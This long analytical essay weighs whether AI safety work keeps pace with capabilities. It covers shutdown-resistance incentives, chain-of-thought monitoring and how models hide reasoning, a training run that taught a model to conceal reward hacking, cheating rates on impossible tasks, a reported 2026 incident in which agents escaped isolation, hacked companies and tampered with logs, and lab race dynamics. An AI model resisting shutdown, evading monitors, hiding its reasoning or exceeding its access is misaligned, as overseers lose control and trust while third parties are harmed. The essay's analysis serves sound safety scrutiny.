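Giving an agent credit for accepting a shutdown does not reliably remove its reason to interfere. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success if left running and a 5% chance of being told to shut down. If a success counts as 1 and an accepted shutdown as *s*, allowing the shutdown is worth 0.76 + 0.05*s* on average, while preventing it is worth 0.8. The agent does better by resisting shutdown if *s* is below 0.8, and by getting itself shut down instead of working if *s* is above 0.8. It has no reason to interfere only when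 *s* is exactly 0.8, and that figure changes whenever its chance of success changes. Changing the agent's goal raises the same difficulty, because an agent with a new goal will usually do less for the old one.

This calculation describes an agent that only maximizes its expected score, and real systems may not be like that. A chatbot, for example, does not resist when the user closes the window. MIRI replies that such systems have also been bad at long projects, and that the two facts are connected. A long project has many obstacles, and a system can finish it only if it keeps finding ways around them to reach its objective. Labs want systems that can finish long projects, so they train them to be persistent.

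But persisting in a task is different from resisting the people who set it. A good architect may work on a building for five years, overcome every planning objection, and still stop when the client cancels. The premise shows what a single-minded system would have reason to do. Whether a lab's training produces such a system or one more like the architect depends on how well good behaviour generalises.

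MIRI extends the argument from conflict over resources to human extinction. People need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which a system could put to other uses. People could also threaten the system by building a rival. MIRI compares the system's attitude toward people to that of builders toward the crabgrass on a construction site.

Some optimists reply with the economic theory of comparative advantage, which shows that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking over than by trading, and points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars. This answers the economic point well, but the conclusion still depends on the system giving human survival almost no weight, which partly successful alignment might be enough to prevent.

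### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most technologies became safe through failure. Engineers studied why aircraft crashed and built safer planes. MIRI argues that superintelligence breaks this pattern because many of its problems do not appear in weaker systems, so people have to solve them on the "first critical try." People can learn little about a system capable of seizing control by studying one that is not.

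MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never rest, to show how unequal a conflict would be. Each would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance that quickly, since experiments take time, but expects them to find ways to manage with fewer experiments.

The opposing view is that developers will learn and correct mistakes at every step, as they always have. In a podcast interview analysed by Koçak and colleagues, Yann LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that every advance will bring countermeasures. If somebody builds an AI to manipulate people, each person will have an assistant at least as clever to screen it out, much as a spam filter does with email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any one system to gain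 a lasting advantage. People who hold this view can accept that training is imperfect and that systems will sometimes behave badly in new situations, but they dispute the last premise, that such mistakes will be impossible to correct.

Roman Yampolskiy, whom Koçak and colleagues contrast with LeCun, thinks permanent safety would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. People can recover from a mistake in ordinary computer security, but not from one that causes extinction. This is a very high standard, and LeCun would presumably say that no technology has met it.

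The events of 2026 give the gradual view some support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that "rogue" agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They take this as evidence for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour shows up while it is still small. But a small failure helps only if people learn the right lesson from it. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, recalls that Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2016 that researchers could build AGI from familiar methods without learning anything that made alignment more approachable.

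This premise depends more than the other four on how fast AI improves. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objects that MIRI's case relies on a very fast transition, and says people could have three years to work with near-human-level AI before anything much stronger arrives. Three years would allow a great deal of trial and error. But in the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues modelled, the later doublings take only a few weeks each, less time than many companies need to investigate an incident.

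### Can institutions contain it?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the argument. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI capabilities to keep growing, and they think that training models to refuse misuse will always be brittle, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. But they dispute that greater capability would by itself give a system power, arguing that people decide which resources it can reach, however useful those resources might be to it.

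The essay therefore recommends putting most of the protection outside the model. An agent would have access only to what its job requires. Circuit breakers would stop it automatically when it crossed a safety limit, and auditors would test it before and during use. Designers would make its actions reversible where possible. The essay does not recommend having a person approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

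Narayanan and Kapoor think this plan can work even against very capable systems because people will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They admit that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but consider chess unusual because few real tasks depend so much on rapid calculation. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

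AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) agrees that containment is valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because it gives people more time, but doubts that AI will stay at that level. It uses an analogy with espionage to argue that containment without alignment is not enough against a strong enough opponent. A company can keep out ordinary criminals with good passwords, but an intelligence agency that faces a hostile state also has to know whether its own staff are loyal.

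The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. The normal-technology essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. AI Futures Project replies that many people reasoned this way about COVID-19 in early March 2020, when predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. Being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as though it is safe. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a company should spend on a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well.

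In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They still think that extra money does more good when spent on control than on alignment, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But their admission matters because the case for relying on institutions to contain AI depends on those institutions being willing to do it.

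### Could AI do the alignment research?

Pachocki mainly hopes to direct increasingly automated research at alignment. People would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, rather than a superintelligence directly, and that system would help to align the next one, and so on. Each step would be small enough to check, and millions of automated researchers might do decades of work in the time available. This plan conflicts with the premise about judging work, because people would not need to understand everything if they had good reason to trust the AI that did.

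Christiano takes this hope seriously but is not very confident in it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton both gave grim lectures on alignment in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from the same month, he says he expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

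Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, and failures are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. The true figure would be higher if later systems corrected earlier errors, and lower if a flawed system trained its successors to share the flaw.

MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align AI. It also doubts that people could recognise a correct solution, because even human experts have strong incentives to deceive themselves about their favourite proposals. Some alignment work suits automation, such as running experiments and searching for failures. But judging whether a safety argument is sound is an open-ended task that is hard to score, and current models are not good at such tasks, as METR found with the AI evaluations they designed.

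The plan therefore depends on AI becoming good at alignment research before it becomes too capable to supervise. Pachocki does not assume this will happen, and warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

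## Is safety work at the leading labs keeping up?

Pachocki's warning is about how fast safety work is progressing relative to model capabilities. Safety work lags when methods good enough for a given level of capability arrive after that capability does. This can happen even when safety methods improve every year, because the models can improve faster. If a board hears that this year's models behave better than last year's, it can't tell from that alone whether safety work is lagging, even if the report is true.

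### How automation could widen a gap

Suppose a lab starts two programmes on the same day, one to build a more capable model and the other to develop the methods to make that model safe. Each would take human researchers 12 months. If AI speeds up the capability work tenfold and the safety work threefold, the model is ready after 1.2 months and the safety methods after 4. Both programmes finish much sooner than they would have without AI, but for 2.8 months the lab has a model that it does not know how to make safe.

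The table compares this with some other speed-ups. All the numbers are invented.

| Speed-up of capability work | Speed-up of safety work | Model ready | Safety methods ready | Gap | Capability progress during the gap, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 months | 12 months | None | None |
| 2× | 1.5× | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months | 4 months' worth |
| 10× | 3× | 1.2 months | 4 months | 2.8 months | 28 months' worth |
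| 10× | 10× | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | None | None |

The gaps in the two middle rows differ by less than a month, but in the faster case the lab makes seven times as much progress before its safety methods are ready. If it starts on the next model straight away, the gap also grows. By month 4, when the safety methods for the first model are ready, the lab has finished its third model and is working on its fourth. If it instead waited for the safety methods each time, capability would advance three times as fast as today rather than ten times.

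AI would have to do 90% of capability work to make it ten times faster, and two-thirds of safety work to make it three times faster, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. A fairly small difference in what AI can do would therefore be enough to produce this gap. Safety work may well leave more for people to do, because so much of it calls for judgement that is hard to score.

Current AI systems are weak at this kind of judgement, according to *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), which measured how closely their research choices matched those of human researchers. The systems scored 0.65 for writing up findings they were given, 0.36 for designing experiments to test a given idea, and 0.15 for coming up with ideas, or 0.29 when only the best idea for each paper counted. A low score doesn't prove that an idea was bad, since an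 AI could depart from the human choice and do better. The same weakness would slow down capability work, so it is evidence that safety work is falling behind only if safety work needs more of this judgement than capability work does.

So far the speed-ups are much smaller than tenfold. METR estimates that the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but gives no matching figure for safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had taken over some components. If that is right, automation is unlikely to have opened much of a gap between capabilities and safety work at Google yet.

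The size of any gap will also vary by field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity because both are largely digital. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI checks whether its alignment training has worked mainly by monitoring the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this method alongside others, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

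Monitoring would be much less useful if models could control what their reasoning reveals. In OpenAI's first tests, its models struggled to do this, even after researchers told them about the monitoring. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and additional post-training reduced it. OpenAI concluded that the problem was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

The position had changed by September 2026, when Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing." He gave three reasons:

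- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unscored.
- AI is getting better at reasoning about its own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training has made models much smarter even when they write down no reasoning, and a monitor cannot read what a model never writes.

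*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post about GPT-6 Astra's system card, reports that monitoring works substantially less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much better at doing things without writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and much better at controlling the chain of thought it does write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays news reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Such a network runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so the extra thinking produces no text. The LessWrong post cautions that some people read too much into these reports.

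The trend probably extends beyond Astra. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. Models that predict text better in pre-training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a network's design also allow this. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. These are all common ways to make models more capable, and OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

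This is strong evidence that one important safety method is weakening. OpenAI has little to gain from announcing it. The company describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to develop or use. But the November study measured what models can do, and a model that can hide its reasoning may not tend to do so. OpenAI also calls its measures imperfect proxies.

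A replacement may also arrive in time. Pachocki thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to train monitors with direct access to the network's internal activity. He also expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If labs do hold their models back until they can monitor them, safety work will not fall behind.

Safety testing has already lagged behind a model release in one case. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, stronger than any current model's. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not exist yet.

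### Google's accidental experiment

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

According to results Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

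If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number it didn't mention in its chain of thought would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A perfect monitor of the chain of thought would have shown a slight improvement even though the total rose. A cruder monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half.

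This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so it is not evidence of how often Google's released models hide their shortcuts. It shows that one mistake in a training setup can make a model appear to improve while it is getting worse. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with less effect. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company concluded that accidentally scoring the models' chains of thought was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage may depend on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts.

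### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a failure of monitoring. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each isolated from the others. The agents communicated anyway, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

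According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. It later emerged that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and had broken into a second company. Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies, during tests that Anthropic ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

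Much of this was a failure to use existing safeguards, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the attack. A lab can turn on safeguards it already has much faster than it can invent new ones, so this kind of lag should be easier to fix. But this failure also makes the labs' published safety tests less informative. Alan Chan, lead author of the paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters that those tests may not represent the conditions in which the labs actually use their models.

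Other details suggest that good enough methods did not exist. The note-passing went on for months, so it is hard to blame on the settings of a single test. The records of about 1,200 agents are also too long for people to read in full, so investigators reviewed them with AI tools, which Chan called "super, super unreliable."

OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. This is arguably more worrying than the first incident, because the company already knew about the danger and had good reason to prevent a repeat. But a few incidents can't establish how common such behaviour is. That would require knowing how many times agents ran without causing trouble and how thoroughly anyone checked.

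### Incident counts and outside assessments

Wider counts of AI incidents have risen, but they are weak evidence that safety work is falling behind. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. People also used AI much more in 2025. If use had doubled, for example, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. Companies and journalists may also have become more likely to report incidents, which would explain part of the rise.

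The AI Index also found that developers report results on responsible-AI benchmarks much less often than on capability benchmarks. This matters more to a director than the incident count because, without regular results from the same safety tests, a board can't easily tell whether its company is improving or how it compares with competitors.

Experts outside the labs mostly describe the available safeguards as inadequate. Wray notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of significant limitations in technical safeguards. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, and that the problem of reliably using AI to oversee other AI is still unsolved. Chan's co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so some insiders share these concerns.

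These warnings are consistent with METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, because a weak safeguard may be good enough for a model that could not cause a catastrophe anyway. METR was judging the risk at that time, but whether safety work is falling behind depends on whether safeguards will be ready for later models.

In November 2026, Cheng observed that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. Anthropic does alignment research, but without a public target, outsiders have nothing to compare its progress with.

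### Are newer models better behaved?

The simplest evidence that safety work is keeping up is that some newer models behave better than older ones. Pachocki, for example, has said that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so finding less bad behaviour in it could mean that it behaves better, that the company is missing more of the bad behaviour, or both.

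Tests on impossible tasks avoid part of this difficulty. If a coding problem has no honest solution and the model produces code that passes the tests anyway, it must have cheated, whatever it wrote in its chain of thought. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated.

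| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The improvement is largest when the model was told not to cheat. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with that instruction than without it, while Mythos Preview cheated about 70% less. Anthropic also saw no clear signs that Mythos Preview had unexpected goals of its own.

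Google has some encouraging results too. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In all such tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

New models sometimes behave worse than earlier ones. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate. Even if the rate of bad behaviour falls steadily, the total number of incidents may rise. A lab that halves the rate but gives its agents ten times as much work will have five times as many incidents.

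These results also don't establish what standard a model should meet, which depends on how it is used. A model that cheats on 3.8% of impossible tasks might be fine for drafting marketing copy that a person will review, but the same rate could be unacceptable in an agent that helps to train its successor. To show that safety work is keeping up, a lab would have to state the standard for each use and show that its model met it before that use began.

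### Can AI speed up safety research too?

If AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work, the gap in the opening example disappears. The best-known evidence that it might comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They chose the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

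They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the student could answer 80% with ideal training. A method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. AI agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example, the student would answer 64.6% of the questions correctly at 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine agents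 were all instances of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and could share findings on a forum and submit methods to a server for scoring.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. But a lab can buy another 800 agent-hours much more easily than it can hire more alignment researchers. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to work on them, so cheap agent labour could help substantially.

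A more serious limitation is that the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder. The models were also small, with about 4 billion weights in the student and half a billion in the teacher. A method that works only in the conditions where the agents developed it has much the same fault as a model that behaves well only in training.

A follow-up study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had more durable results. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on known problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the safeguards. The agents competed with 28 experienced researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after six hours of repeatedly adjusting a method and keeping what raised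 the score. Giving them a human idea to start from did not help.

Anthropic reports that the agents' methods improved safety scores across ten types of failure without making the model less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over longer conversations. This partly answers the worry about results that vanish, although the larger model may still be far smaller than a leading one.

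The human researchers had to submit a single idea, while the agents could test theirs and try again. The study therefore shows that agents with feedback can beat people without it, which is a weaker result than beating people who can also run experiments. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system for generating research proposals, points out that in automated research, when the same system comes up with an idea and carries it out, it is hard to tell whether a success is due to the idea or the execution.

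Both studies gave the agents a problem that people had already defined and a score to improve. Where safety work can take that form, these results suggest that AI could speed it up a great deal, perhaps as much as it could speed up capability work. They are much weaker evidence of how well AI could find failures that nobody has described yet, or decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Those tasks would limit the pace of safety work if AI took over everything else.

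Automated safety research also has to produce conclusions that people can rely on. Suppose three AI reviewers check a safety argument, and each misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may all miss it one time in ten, and a lab that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of this by a factor of 100.

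*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes ways to test how well agents handle such problems. One is to have them make predictions about correlated events, to see whether they combine the evidence correctly. Another is to give them the notes and code from a finished research project, up to a certain point, and compare how they continue it with what the human researchers did. A third is to have non-experts use agents to work on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, and check the results against the known answers. A lab could run tests like these before relying on automated safety research, and its board could ask to see the results.

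## What pushes a lab to put capability first?

Competition may lead a lab's managers to spend less on safety than they think wise, even if they all want safe systems. If precautions slow a lab down and finishing first is worth a great deal, each lab has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would without competitors. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

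### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ (mu). Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

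A team scores 1 if its own AI comes first and works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, which stands for enmity, is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

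Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either one is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected score of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected score becomes 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. It gains by accepting a 10% risk of disaster if it wins, and its rival then has the same reason to lower its safety.

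The teams stop at s = 0.5, where each has an expected score of 0.25. A team that lowered s to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would expect 0.405 × 0.6, or about 0.243. Neither team can gain by changing s on its own. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected score is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

The general formula comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety, ε, against its cost. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cost is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the two equal gives:

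s = µ / (e × n)

If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to four cases, all with µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
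| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters far more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and hostility (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

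More surprisingly, knowing more about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak reduces safety to compensate. In the two-team case with e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows, so the race is more dangerous when it is close.

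### How real labs differ from the model

In the model, whoever finishes first wins the whole prize. Real labs share a market, the lead passes from one to another, and customers can switch to a better AI system next month, so a small lead is worth less than in the model. Labs also make many decisions rather than one, and can become more careful after an accident.

Treating a rival's success as no better than a disaster is also an extreme attitude, especially if the disaster might kill everyone at both companies. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk entirely when the teams know nothing about each other's capability. But the people in charge act on how they see their rivals, and they may exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues, who mostly discuss competition between countries, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans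 talk as though it were.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It includes only the winner's precautions, but a lab in third place can also cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that every lab knows exactly how much risk it is taking. When labs disagree about the danger, the lab that most underestimates it will take the fewest precautions and is more likely to lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops two of these assumptions. In its model, arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize but doesn't guarantee a win. With three labs, a year's lead over the other two raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

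In Gan's main example, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that would raise its chance of avoiding catastrophe from, say, 50% to about 54%. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the month if it raised that chance from 50% to about 50.1%. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and a smaller part from each lab ignoring what the other two would lose.

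Gan's model shows that rational companies could race even if they fully understood the danger. It doesn't prove that competition is the main cause of haste at real labs. Gan set the strength of competition so that labs in the model would put half their computing power into capability research, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an AI Futures Project scenario. If that chance is 25% instead, competition explains less than half of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

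Gan also finds that labs partly cancel out extra safety work by going faster. When every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the share for capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. These numbers are not realistic, because they leave no computing power for customers, which no real company could sustain. The mechanism is more plausible, since a lab that feels safer has less reason to wait.

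Openness has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that learn how capable their rivals are usually take more risks. In Gan's, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings stop racing because none of them can get ahead. These results are compatible because knowing how good a rival's technology is differs from having it. But Gan notes that real labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

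### How much do labs spend on safety?

If competition squeezes safety work, the effect should show in how labs divide their staff, money and computing power. Good figures are hard to find, partly because a manager can count the same project as either safety or capability work. Gan's figure of 5% of computing power is an assumption. A Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), counted about 25 people on OpenAI's superintelligence safety team in May 2024. That count is more than two years old and covers one team at one lab, leaving out OpenAI's other safety staff.

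Growth in a lab's safety budget can also hide a decline in safety's share of the total. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If the lab doubled the computing power it uses for safety work that year, it could truthfully announce a record increase even though safety's share had halved.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

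About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including extra capacity between quarterly budgets, even though the team was using far less than the promised amount. In December 2023, the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later gave to its automated researchers. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

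The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and Sutskever lost his influence as a result, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. But Leike publicly supported their account after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

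The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it referred only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One possible reading was 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled each year, that fixed amount would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. A board that approves a pledge like this needs to know whether the percentage applies to current or future computing power.

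In 2024, within days of Leike's resignation, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the computing power and moved its members to other groups. The four years don't end until July 2027. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model." They described an approach based more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones, with "harmony of safety and capabilities."

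### Disputes at OpenAI

Other technology companies have treated safety teams similarly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a 2024 commentary, cites Meta and Google as earlier examples of a pattern in which executives support a safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial incentives take over. The company eventually dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

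In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allegedly shut down its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

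OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Constantin notes that nobody disputes that responsibility was divided by subject, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

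The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether these people still make up a team. That matters because some dangers involve more than one subject. An agent that is fairly good at biology and very good at breaking into laboratories' computers might worry somebody who looked at both abilities, but not a specialist who looked at only one. Constantin thinks no single team now sees everything, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. Outsiders can't easily tell from an organisation chart who is right.

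In the next dispute, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details.

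The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on the social network X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
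- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

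The letter denies that any of them leaked information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni went further on social media, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

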